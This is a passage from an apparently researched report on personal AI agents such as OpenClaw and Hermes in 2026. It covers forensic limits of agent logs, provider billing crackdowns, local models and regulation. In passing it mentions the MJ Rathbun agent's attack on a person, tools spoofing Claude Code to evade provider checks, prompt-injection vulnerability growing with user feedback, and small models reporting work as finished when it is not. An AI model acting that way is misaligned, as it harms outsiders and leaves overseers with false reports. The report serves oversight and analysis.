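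The files can mislead an investigator. When an agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user", so an investigator could blame a person for an order the main agent gave. The operator may also have seen far less than the transcript contains, because OpenClaw often keeps tool details and the model's reasoning out of the chat.

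Some things cannot be recovered. OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the full text it sent to the model, and the memory files may have changed since. The disk holds only the reasoning that the provider chose to return, which for Claude and Gemini is a summary. Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that even a model's full written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer.

An investigator also cannot rely on repeating the request to see what OpenClaw did. Gruber and Hilgert could not get it to behave identically twice, even when they held constant everything they could control. When asked to set a reminder, it might create a scheduled job or edit HEARTBEAT.md, which leave traces in different places.

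The operator can also alter the evidence, since the transcripts are ordinary text files. If a tool request appears in OpenClaw's running logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours whenever it starts up. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward about six days after the attack, and a single restart in the last few of those days would have deleted the log from the day of the attack. An investigator who starts the agent to see how it works could accidentally delete the same log.

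## Anthropic's limits on OpenClaw users in 2026

Anthropic cannot change an installed copy of OpenClaw, but in early 2026 many OpenClaw agents ran on its Claude models. During the year, Anthropic forced the project to change its name and repeatedly changed the terms on which subscribers could use OpenClaw. The dispute was about cost and business, and Anthropic's stated reasons did not concern the agents' behavior.

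### A complaint about the name

Steinberger dropped the name Clawdbot in January 2026 because Anthropic made a trademark complaint that it sounded like "Claude", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

A trademark covers a product's name, so the complaint did not affect the code. Copies already installed as Clawdbot kept working, and the renamed version could still use Claude. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* allows developers to state in plain text that their product runs Claude Code, but prohibits them from using Anthropic's names in the product's name.

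### Subscriptions, API keys and the January blocks

An operator can pay for Claude by monthly subscription or by the token. In 2026, a subscription cost a flat $20 a month for the Pro plan and $100 or $200 for the two Max plans, and it allowed use up to a limit. Subscribers sign in through *OAuth*, which gives a program a temporary pass instead of the person's password. Customers who pay by the token use an API key.

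Subscribers and API customers can use the same Anthropic models, but heavy use is much cheaper with a subscription. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes a programmer on Hacker News who said that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while the most expensive Max plan cost $200 a month.

Anthropic intended its subscription sign-in only for its own programs, such as Claude Code, but some outside tools used it by identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. In early January, Anthropic began blocking them. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He said outside tools caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic could not diagnose without the data its own program would have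 supplied, and that users tended to blame the model for these faults.

The blocks mainly disrupted OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They also triggered automatic bans on some accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that these bans were a mistake and began to reverse them. The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson called the policy "very customer hostile". Another developer thought it was gentle because Anthropic could have closed the accounts or charged API prices retroactively.

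In February, Anthropic added the restriction to its legal page, according to the documentation of Moltis, another open-source agent. Moltis accepts only API keys for Claude because Anthropic gives other projects no way to register for its subscription sign-in.

### The cut-off on 4 April

On 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside tools such as OpenClaw from the next day. Subscribers could keep using Claude in OpenClaw if they bought "extra usage" on top of their plan or switched to an API key. As Heise's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions* reports, nothing changed for people who already paid through the API.

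Anthropic offered discounts on prepaid usage, refunds on request and a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) presents the credit as a way to "celebrate the launch of usage bundles".

Cherny said that demand for Claude had grown and that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already tightened its limits at busy times, and that heavy use by agents could leave less capacity for everyone else.

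Agents also differ in how well they use *prompt caching*, in which the provider stores text it has already processed so that a repeated opening costs less. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) says Anthropic designed its own tools to reuse as much text as possible. OpenClaw's *Anthropic* lists later prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million tokens for new text and $0.20 for text read from the cache, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs 40 cents to send as new text and 2 cents from the cache. If the cache lasts five minutes, an agent that wakes every 30 minutes would miss the discount each time.

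Cherny himself contributed improvements to OpenClaw's caching, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. This suggests that Anthropic's concern about cost was genuine, since it would have had little reason to make OpenClaw cheaper to run if it only wanted to drive the tool away.

Steinberger, by then an OpenAI employee, and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change, and got it delayed by one week. According to The Next Web, Steinberger then accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product before moving to "lock out open source". "Lock out" is an exaggeration, because anyone could still run OpenClaw on Claude at API prices. But Anthropic gave its own products an advantage by keeping Claude Code in the flat-rate plans.

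Anthropic later included an always-on agent in those plans too. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) describes the agent, which reviews a subscriber's connected accounts every few hours. If it ran every three hours, it would run eight times a day, while OpenClaw's default heartbeat runs 48 times. A flat price can therefore work for an always-on agent, especially if the company that sets the price also controls how often the agent runs.

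### How much a day of OpenClaw cost

Press reports of how much OpenClaw users had been saving varied widely. Heise's video team measured its own spending in January, and Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* gave a personal figure from its author, an analyst who used OpenClaw as a daily assistant. The Next Web gave a much higher range without a source. The table compares a month at each rate with the $200 plan.

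| Source | Basis | Cost per day | Cost over 30 days | Multiple of the $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | One analyst's heavy personal use | $25–50 | $750–1,500 | 4–8 |
| Heise | One day of testing with Claude Opus through the API | $109.55 | $3,287 | 16 |
| The Next Web | None given | $1,000–5,000 | $30,000–150,000 | 150–750 |

The highest range is hard to believe as a typical cost. At $5 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 200 million tokens, over 40 times what an agent would use in a day if it sent a long history with every heartbeat. The Next Web also reports that users' costs rose by 10 to 50 times, far less than its daily figures imply. Its estimate of more than 135,000 running copies matches SecurityScorecard's February count of copies exposed to the internet. That count did not measure how many people used Claude.

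The two figures with a known basis come from demanding users, so most people probably spent less. They also show what customers would have paid at API prices, which normally include a profit margin, so Anthropic's own costs were probably lower.

### The credit that never took effect

Anthropic soon loosened the April rule. On 21 April, ClawdBytes' *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff had approved one way to connect OpenClaw to a subscription. The operator installs Claude Code on the same computer and signs in to it, and OpenClaw passes its requests to Claude Code without ever handling the login itself.

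In May, Anthropic announced that a separate monthly credit would cover such use from 15 June. The code editor company Zed, whose customers the change would have affected, listed credits of $20 for Pro and $100 or $200 for the Max plans. Anthropic would have charged use against the credit at API prices, and unused credit would have expired at the end of the month. At the Forrester analyst's rate of $25 to $50 a day, $200 would have lasted four to eight days.

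Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* describes subscribers replying to the announcement by calling it "gaslighting" and threatening to switch to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI offered new business customers two months of Codex for free.

Anthropic paused the plan for revision just before it was due to start. It told customers that "nothing changes for now," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026). Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that automated use of Claude Code and use through outside apps still count against ordinary subscription limits. On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, but these cover only work done with an API key.

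How users connect to Claude still matters. In July, the blog post Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) described signing in to Claude directly from Pi, the agent software inside OpenClaw. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would charge for each token as extra usage, and the blogger found that Anthropic did. On its legal page, Anthropic also still forbids developers to route requests through their users' subscriptions and reserves the right to enforce this without notice.

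An operator who changed nothing between March and July could therefore have gone from a flat price to a metered one and back. OpenClaw's documentation warns that Anthropic can change the billing "without an OpenClaw release".

An API key is safer from this kind of change, but Anthropic has also withdrawn API access for business reasons. In August 2025 it revoked OpenAI's access. VentureBeat recounts that sources had told Wired that OpenAI was using Claude to benchmark its own models. Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut nearly all the capacity it sold to the coding company Windsurf, with less than a week's notice.

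### What users did after the cut-off

The Forrester analyst refused to pay $25 to $50 a day. On a colleague's advice, the analyst used OpenRouter to send the assistant's requests to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, which cut the cost to roughly a twentieth, or $1.25 to $2.50 a day. The assistant kept its accumulated history, and the analyst kept paying Anthropic for a Claude Max subscription for serious programming.

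Kimi also ran on a company's servers, so the analyst had changed providers but still depended on one. The analyst also considered running a model at home on a gaming PC with 24 GB of graphics memory, or buying a Mac Studio with 256 GB, which had a wait of about five months.

Axios also found users looking into local models to avoid usage limits, and Forrester reported that others on Reddit gave up Anthropic altogether. It is unclear whether the people who threatened to move to Codex did so. These accounts show which options people considered but not how many chose each one, and users who quietly paid the higher bill had less reason to post.

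### Google's suspensions in February

In February, six weeks before Anthropic's cut-off, Google took harsher action against OpenClaw users. It cut off people who had connected OpenClaw to its Gemini models through their accounts for Antigravity, Google's coding program. Many of them paid about $250 a month, and many said they had received no warning.

Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said "malicious usage" had slowed the service for everyone else, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users*, though he acknowledged that some of the customers responsible did not know they were breaking the rules. A support reply that one customer posted online described the offence as "the use of Antigravity servers to power a non-Antigravity product".

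In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Khoshbahar described four days of silence from support. Another customer in the thread waited three weeks, then learned that Google had a "zero tolerance policy" and could not reverse the suspension. Google later reversed it. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, another thread on the forum, a staff member announced an automatic "unban for all affected accounts", and some users confirmed they had regained access.

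Steinberger called Google's suspensions "draconian" and said he would remove support for Antigravity from OpenClaw, according to Business Today's *Google restricts Antigravity users tied to suspicious OpenClaw behaviour* (2026). He added that "Even Anthropic pings me and is nice about issues". Anthropic's April cut-off also had milder effects, because subscribers kept Claude Code and could pay to continue with OpenClaw, while Google's customers lost Antigravity itself and a related command-line tool.

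Some customers claimed to have lost their whole Google accounts, but Google said it had blocked only Antigravity, and the support reply is consistent with this. The difference matters if an agent uses Google's model and reads Gmail, because a ban on the whole account would cut off both, and switching models would not restore the mailbox.

### How a provider recognises OpenClaw

A program normally identifies itself when it contacts a provider's servers, but it can send a false name. OpenClaw's documentation says that with one type of subscription login, its requests carry a Claude Code version number. A provider that wants to detect outside frameworks therefore needs evidence beyond the name a program sends.

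The text of a request can show that it came from OpenClaw. OpenClaw's standing instructions run to tens of thousands of characters and mention its files and tools by name, so they are easy to recognise unless the operator rewrites them. But a search for names can also flag programmers who aren't running OpenClaw. The developer Theo Brown found that Claude Code might refuse a request, or charge extra for it, if a recent note in a project's change history mentioned OpenClaw in a certain format. According to the AI company MindStudio, an Anthropic employee attributed the fault to "third-party harness detection".

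Patterns of use are harder to disguise, because a person stops to read and sleep, while an always-on agent may send a request every half hour through the night. Google compared customers' traffic with what Antigravity would normally produce. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in many of the blocked accounts, over 90% of the activity came from something other than Antigravity.

A provider can learn more when its own software runs on the operator's computer, as Claude Code does when OpenClaw works through it. In July, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) reported that Claude Code contained a hidden marker that recorded where it sent its traffic. OpenClaw can contact Anthropic without Claude Code by using an API key.

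### What a provider can see and take back

All these methods identify the framework, which is enough to enforce a billing rule. To close an account because an agent is harming someone, a provider has to work out what the agent is doing and why.

An agent's requests to the model provider contain the operator's instructions, the text the agent reads and the reported results of its actions. The provider also knows the customer's account, payment details and times of use. If an agent drafts a threatening message, the provider's systems have the full text before the framework sends it.

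An agent's requests usually don't include the operator's purpose. A salesperson or a fraudster could ask for the email addresses of a company's staff, and the agent would collect them in the same way. The operator may also split the work among several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

The provider also cannot see what happens on the computer between requests. Ma and colleagues quoted a Reddit user who had OpenClaw write a script that paid for parking. The provider could have seen the script as the model wrote it. But if the user's computer then ran the script every morning without calling the model, the provider would not have seen the payments, and cancelling the account would not have stopped them.

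## Hermes Agent and models that run at home

Operators who run the model on their own computer don't depend on a provider's prices or risk a suspension. Hermes Agent is one framework that supports this. Nous Research, an AI lab in New York, released it in February 2026 under the MIT licence. Hermes does much the same things as OpenClaw. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, it differs mainly in its memory and in how it builds skills for itself. Hermes also works with rented models, so installing it doesn't by itself make an agent local.

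### How Hermes writes and revises its skills

An OpenClaw agent can write skills, but Hermes prompts the model to do so as a routine part of its work. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes standing instructions for the model to record a procedure after it has worked out a job with several steps, found a way past errors or received a correction from the user. The model saves a text file with the steps in order, the commands that worked and the known pitfalls. The file should state a lesson, such as "Check the date format before importing", without recounting the failed import behind it.

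Like OpenClaw, Hermes at first gives the model only the names and short descriptions of its skills, which come to about 3,000 tokens.

CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* describes a test with a local model, qwen3-coder:30b, which the tester says runs comfortably on a laptop. The tester gave Hermes a short script for training a simple classifier. The script crashed because the data had commas inside numbers, words where the script needed numbers, and blanks. The tester told Hermes to run the script, read each error and keep editing until it worked, but didn't mention skills. Hermes fixed the script in 14 tool calls and then wrote a skill called "data-cleaning-for-machine-learning".

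The repaired script reported 100% accuracy. But the original script tested the classifier on the same rows it was trained on, and if Hermes didn't change that, the score is very weak evidence of how the classifier would do on new data. A skill written after such a success could repeat the same weak test in later projects.

Hermes also revises skills in the background. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, a separate copy of the agent reviews the work about every ten turns and can rewrite any skill it learns from, including skills the operator wrote or downloaded. A weekly clean-up, also called the Curator, archives skills that the background review created and the agent has not used for 30 days, unless the operator has pinned them or a scheduled job needs them. The operator can restore an archived skill with one command.

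By default, Hermes saves all these changes automatically. The operator can require approval for each one, and Nous Research gives "small models that misjudge what they learned" as a reason to do so. Hermes also keeps a record of changes, so the operator can undo a single edit.

Once the background review has changed a skill that came with Hermes, ordinary updates stop overwriting that skill, which reduces the developer's influence over its own software. If Nous Research later corrects a mistake in the skill, the operator won't get the correction until they restore the official version.

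There is some evidence that Hermes gets more done than OpenClaw. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), it completed more tasks with each of the six models tested in both frameworks. Its average lead was 2.4 percentage points in the first trial and 5.6 in the second, though in a third of the comparisons the lead was a single task. Hermes used 1.9 times as many tokens in the second trial. The frameworks differ in more than their skills, so the result doesn't show how much the skills contributed.

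Learning from users can also make an agent less safe. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) reports that personal agents became less robust to prompt injection as they adapted to user feedback. The researchers used OpenClaw with two learning systems, and the experiments included 60 skill libraries, each developed over only 12 conversations. The study did not include Hermes, but Hermes also learns from its users' corrections and could have the same weakness.

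### What Nous Research receives

Nous Research's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* states that Hermes "does not collect telemetry, usage data, or analytics" and stores conversations, memory and skills on the operator's machine. Hermes would therefore send even less data than OpenClaw, which checks for a new version daily. The Curator's documentation uses the term "usage telemetry" for a local file that counts how often the agent uses each skill.

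Nous Research's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 10 November, is much broader. It names Hermes Agent among the services it covers, and the data the company may collect through them includes prompts, outputs, conversation history, tool interactions and telemetry.

The two documents are probably compatible, because Nous Research also sells access to models through a service called Nous Portal and offers connectors that link Hermes to email, calendars and other accounts. Operators who use these services send data to the company, but those who use only the free program with another provider or a local model apparently don't. The policy doesn't clearly distinguish these cases, so people who read it alone could think that every copy of Hermes sends data to its developer. The FAQ alone could leave them thinking that the company never receives any of their data.

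Nous Research stores Nous Portal customers' prompts and uses them for training unless they turn on "Privacy Mode". Its policy says it does not use data from Google accounts to train general models. If an operator links a mailbox through a connector, the company and its contractors store the login credentials and a log of the agent's actions, even in Privacy Mode. An operator could therefore run the model at home and still have records of the agent's email activity on Nous Research's servers.

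### Calling a model on the same computer

To use a local model, the operator installs a program such as Ollama, which loads an open-weight model and answers requests, then gives Hermes the program's address on the same computer. Hermes requires a context window of at least 64,000 tokens. It waits up to 30 minutes for a local model to send text, instead of the usual two, because home computers can take a long time to process a long prompt.

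A home computer may be able to handle only one request at a time, so the model may reject a new message from the operator while it is running the background review of earlier work. Nous Research advises waiting a moment and trying again.

When someone asks this agent to clear their unread email, the requests that would otherwise go to a provider stay on the machine. No company can end the run by closing an account, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT. No provider has a log of the requests either, so in a case like MJ Rathbun's, the only full record would be on the operator's disk, where the operator could edit or delete it.

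Nobody can replace the model with a safer version from outside, either. A provider can change or retire a model on its servers for every customer at once, but when the developer of an open-weight model publishes an improved version, the old one keeps working wherever people have downloaded it. The developer therefore has to make its safety decisions before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot measured its new model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that attack software flaws, and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Such measures are not permanent, because people who have a model's weights can remove its safety training.

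Hermes has no content filter of its own. It has a list of dangerous commands, such as deleting files in bulk, and asks for approval before running them. Nous Research explains that when a model declines a request in words, the refusal normally comes from the model or its provider. A local model has no provider, so if the model writes a threatening letter, Hermes will not block it because of its contents.

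The operator can still stop everything, and services such as Gmail and GitHub can lock the agent out. Unplugging the router cuts the agent off from all of these services at once, although the agent can keep changing files on the computer. An internet provider could disconnect the whole household, but it would normally see only encrypted traffic and have no reason to suspect an agent.

The remaining limit is the cost of hardware, which determines how capable a model the operator can run.

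### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters are numbers, and the computer needs fast access to nearly all of them to produce each token. The memory they take up is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish a model's parameters at 16 bits each. To save memory, operators can use a version that stores each parameter in 4 bits. This reduces the number of possible values for each parameter from 65,536 to 16, which reduces accuracy somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB, and one with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB.

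The table applies the formula to models of different sizes. In *Chat from the terminal against local vLLM*, NVIDIA recommends Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for running Hermes on its DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Amazon's Ergo is another large open-weight model.

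| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very small model | 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| A typical home-sized model | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 1,500 GB |

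The conversation also needs memory. For example, a model with 48 layers that stores 1,024 numbers per layer for every token, at 16 bits each, would need about 98,000 bytes per token, or 6.3 GB for the 64,000 tokens that Hermes requires. With the 15 GB for its parameters, this model would just fit on a gaming PC with 24 GB of graphics memory, like the one the Forrester analyst considered.

The "A3B" in the name of NVIDIA's recommended model means only about 3 billion of its parameters are used to produce each token. This makes the model much faster, but the rest still have to be in memory because they may be needed for the next token. The same applies to the largest models. The Mac Studio on the analyst's list had 256 GB, and it would take six of them to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, not counting memory for the conversation.

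### What "three months behind" measures

People often say that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through a company's servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each leading open model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched its score.

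On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. The lag grows daily until a better open model comes out, so Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka points out that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

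Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index, and its *Data Insights* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, even by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to performance on new tasks.

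All these figures describe the best open model of any size, which in December needed about 1,500 GB of memory. So a company with a rack of servers can run a model that is "three months behind", but a person with a gaming PC has to choose among models about a hundredth of that size.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card, which cost under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag could be longer in everyday use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old.

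Operators with enough money can get around the limit by renting a large server and running an open model there. The hosting company can switch the server off, but it doesn't receive each prompt as a model provider does. Some open models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes.

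### How well home-sized models do an agent's work

*RealClawBench* (2026) compared 14 models on tasks from developers' real OpenClaw sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, completing 65.8% of the tasks. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that would need 15.5 GB at 4 bits, was more than 20 percentage points behind the top models, but a full run cost $1.35 with Gemma, compared with $46.54 with Opus.

Weaker models fall furthest behind on long jobs, where errors build up as they did for AutoGPT. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of ten-step jobs without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 35%. A home model that seems nearly as good as a stronger one in a short chat can therefore fail far more often when the operator leaves it to work alone.

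The framework can matter as much as the model. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on the researchers' own hardware, giving it the same software task in several frameworks. In the most efficient setup, the model used 17,416 tokens and passed under all four test conditions. In another, it used 2.4 million, almost 140 times as many. A home computer that processes 500 tokens a second would take 35 seconds to process the smaller number and 80 minutes to process the larger, if it can't reuse earlier work. The researchers concluded that for jobs of this size, the choice of software was a bigger obstacle than the model's ability. They tested only one task, so the results might differ for harder jobs.

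This is a problem for large frameworks such as OpenClaw, whose long prompt hurt the weaker models in MacAgentBench. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which tested five local frameworks on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, points out that some of these tools rely on the model to format its requests correctly and notice its own errors. Small models often do neither, and an operator may think the agent has finished when it has only produced a confident message.

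Some tests of small models also use equipment that few homes have. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) ran two 4-billion-parameter models on a server card with 81 GB of memory, about 40 times what each model's parameters needed at 4 bits. The models would give much the same answers on a laptop, but more slowly.

### How many operators use a local model

The number of operators who run the model at home is unknown, and running it there makes them hard to count. Nous Research says it collects no usage data from Hermes, OpenRouter's rankings leave out local models, and Ma and colleagues did not label posts by where the model ran.

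Counting Ollama users would not show how many people run Hermes on a local model, because Ollama also offers cloud models. Ollama connects Hermes to an address on the operator's own computer, so Hermes's settings can show a local address even when the operator has picked a cloud model and the prompts go to a company. An operator who isn't sure can disconnect from the internet and send a message, because only a local model will reply.

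The 395 user stories that Nous Research has collected from public posts don't settle it either. In one, Hermes ran on a Mac mini and built a home safety system for the user's 89-year-old grandfather, with panic buttons at the bottom of the stairs. The quoted post names the computer, the home automation software and the type of radio, but not the model, so the model could have run on the Mac mini or in a data centre.

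### Reasons to run a model at home

Privacy is the strongest reason to run a model at home, especially for a lawyer or doctor, who may not be allowed to send clients' or patients' messages to a model provider. Maio argues in *Getting Started with Hermes Agent* that Hermes's lack of telemetry "removes an entire category of compliance questions". That is too generous if the operator rents one of the 200 or more models that Maio also gives as a reason to use Hermes, but the argument is much stronger with a local model.

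A local model keeps the operator's email out of a model provider's logs. But small models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, so a stranger's email may be more likely to make the agent forward something private.

Independence from a supplier also matters, as it did for the OpenClaw users who lost access to Google's and Anthropic's subscription plans. A downloaded model will cost the same and behave the same way next year, even if its developer goes out of business. That permanence also means nobody can recall a dangerous model.

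Running a model at home saves money mainly for people who already own the hardware or keep an agent busy all day. Nous Research calls local models "completely free to run", but that leaves out the computer and the electricity. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives a price of $2 per million tokens sent to that model. At that price, an agent that sends 8,000 tokens every half hour costs about 77 cents a day and would take nearly nine years to use up $2,500, the price of the gaming card. If the agent sends its full history of 100,000 tokens each time, it costs $9.60 a day and reaches $2,500 in under nine months. These sums leave out the cost of replies and discounts for repeated text. The rented model is also far stronger than one that would run at home, and renting a small model costs even less.

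Researchers run models locally because downloaded weights stay the same, while a provider can change a hosted model between two experiments. Other people can therefore repeat the work years later. Researchers can also examine the parameters directly or train them further. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* advertises tools for research, including the export of an agent's recorded steps and a system for training models on them.

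## China's restrictions on OpenClaw and the reach of AI law

Neither a government nor the developer can recall an agent that people have downloaded, but a government can give orders to the organisations that run it. China began doing so in March 2026, when OpenClaw was spreading quickly there. Within a few weeks, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, Baidu and other cloud companies had adopted OpenClaw or a version of it, according to Fortune (2026).

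### Warnings and subsidies in the same weeks

On 10 March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, issued an alert about OpenClaw's "extremely fragile" default security settings. It warned that an attacker who found a way in could easily take over the whole system (China Daily, 2026). CNCERT advised users to tighten network controls, check where plugins came from and install updates, but did not tell them to remove the software.

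A day later, Bloomberg reported stricter measures, citing unnamed people who knew of private notices. Its report, published in The Star as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), describes warnings to government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to tell their superiors about existing installations, which could then be checked for security and removed. Some notices banned certain employees from using OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones connected to the company's network. Others required only prior approval. The Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* therefore goes further than what Bloomberg's sources described.

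At the same time, local governments were offering money to OpenClaw businesses. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published a draft policy on 7 March. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) lists free help with installation, up to 2 million yuan ($290,800) for companies that contribute important code, and a subsidy for one-person companies that covers 30% of their spending on models, up to 1 million yuan a year. The largest sum, 10 million yuan, is offered as an investment in return for a share of the company, though Fortune describes it as a grant.

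Wuxi's high-tech district followed on 9 March, offering up to 5 million yuan in support. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six districts with similar drafts within a week. Cheng thinks such districts, which once competed for firms and jobs, are starting to compete over how many agents they host and how much computing power those agents use.

Futian, another Shenzhen district, went further and used an OpenClaw-based agent in its own offices. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) says the agent reviews seven types of document when somebody applies to change a health permit. It says staff get an opinion within minutes, while a manual check could take a full working day. These figures come from people with an interest in the project, and the article gives no error rate.

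### Rules about where the software may run

The restrictions and the subsidies conflict less than they seem to. Most of the notices Bloomberg described covered particular machines, networks and employees. One of its sources said a ban also extended to the families of military personnel, which could include their home computers, but Bloomberg mentioned no ban on publishing OpenClaw or on private use by the general public. A state bank can enforce a ban at work because it owns the computers and employs the people who use them, but a ban on private laptops is much harder to enforce.

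Advice to the public followed the same approach. On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry association issued guidelines telling individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. The guidelines also advised against using everyday work computers, administrator rights or sensitive personal data (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). These precautions would limit the damage an agent could do to its operator, but they would do much less to protect outsiders, since MJ Rathbun also ran in a virtual machine.

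There is little public evidence of compliance. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences gave users a checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, which tells them to check whether their copy is open to the campus network, turn on authentication, replace their API keys and keep secret research data away from the agent. So at least one state institution passed on the advice and let people keep using OpenClaw. It is not known how many users followed the checklist. The banks may have counted their installations, since some staff had to report them, but only the orders have become public.

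National policy soon moved towards wider use. On 21 April the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster adoption of smart programming tools. Trivium China (2026) interpreted this as a nudge to state-owned firms to adopt agents. On 8 May three government bodies issued a national policy on agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the risks the policy addresses.

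City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes two tiers of regulation. High-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves. The article also attributes a target of 70% adoption by 2027 to the policy, but according to the Cyberspace Administration, that target dates from August 2025 and covers smart devices and similar applications as well as agents.

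A recall could force a hospital to stop using an agent, but it would have little effect on a copy somebody had downloaded at home. A security guideline from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards body, is more relevant to home users. Its March draft dealt with OpenClaw-type agents, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). The final version of 1 July covers agents in general, from the decision to install one to its removal. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* presents it as support for individuals and organisations rather than new legal duties.

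### The Dutch warning

The Dutch data protection authority, the AP, warned about OpenClaw on 12 February, almost four weeks before CNCERT. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor grote beveiligingsrisico's bij AI-agents* reports that the AP advised keeping such agents off any system with confidential data, including customer files, personnel records, accounts and identity documents. The AP also asked parents to check whether their children were running one at home.

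This is close in substance to the Chinese guidelines, but ignoring it has different consequences. A Chinese bank employee who broke a ban would be disobeying an employer, even if nothing went wrong. The AP issued no ban, but it reminded organisations and individual users that they remain responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A Dutch company's legal exposure therefore depends on what its agent does with personal data. The AP added that developers and users of open-source software must still limit risks in advance.

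The AP also wanted the EU to make clear that its AI Act covers agents, so that authorities could keep unsafe ones off the market. In May, ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed this in its published answers, although the Act doesn't define the term "AI agent". ("AI brokers" is a mistranslation of "AI agents".) In an earlier version of its answer, the Commission called its views on agents "only preliminary". Even if the Act covers agents, it may not place any duty on the person who runs one.

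### A hobbyist under the AI Act

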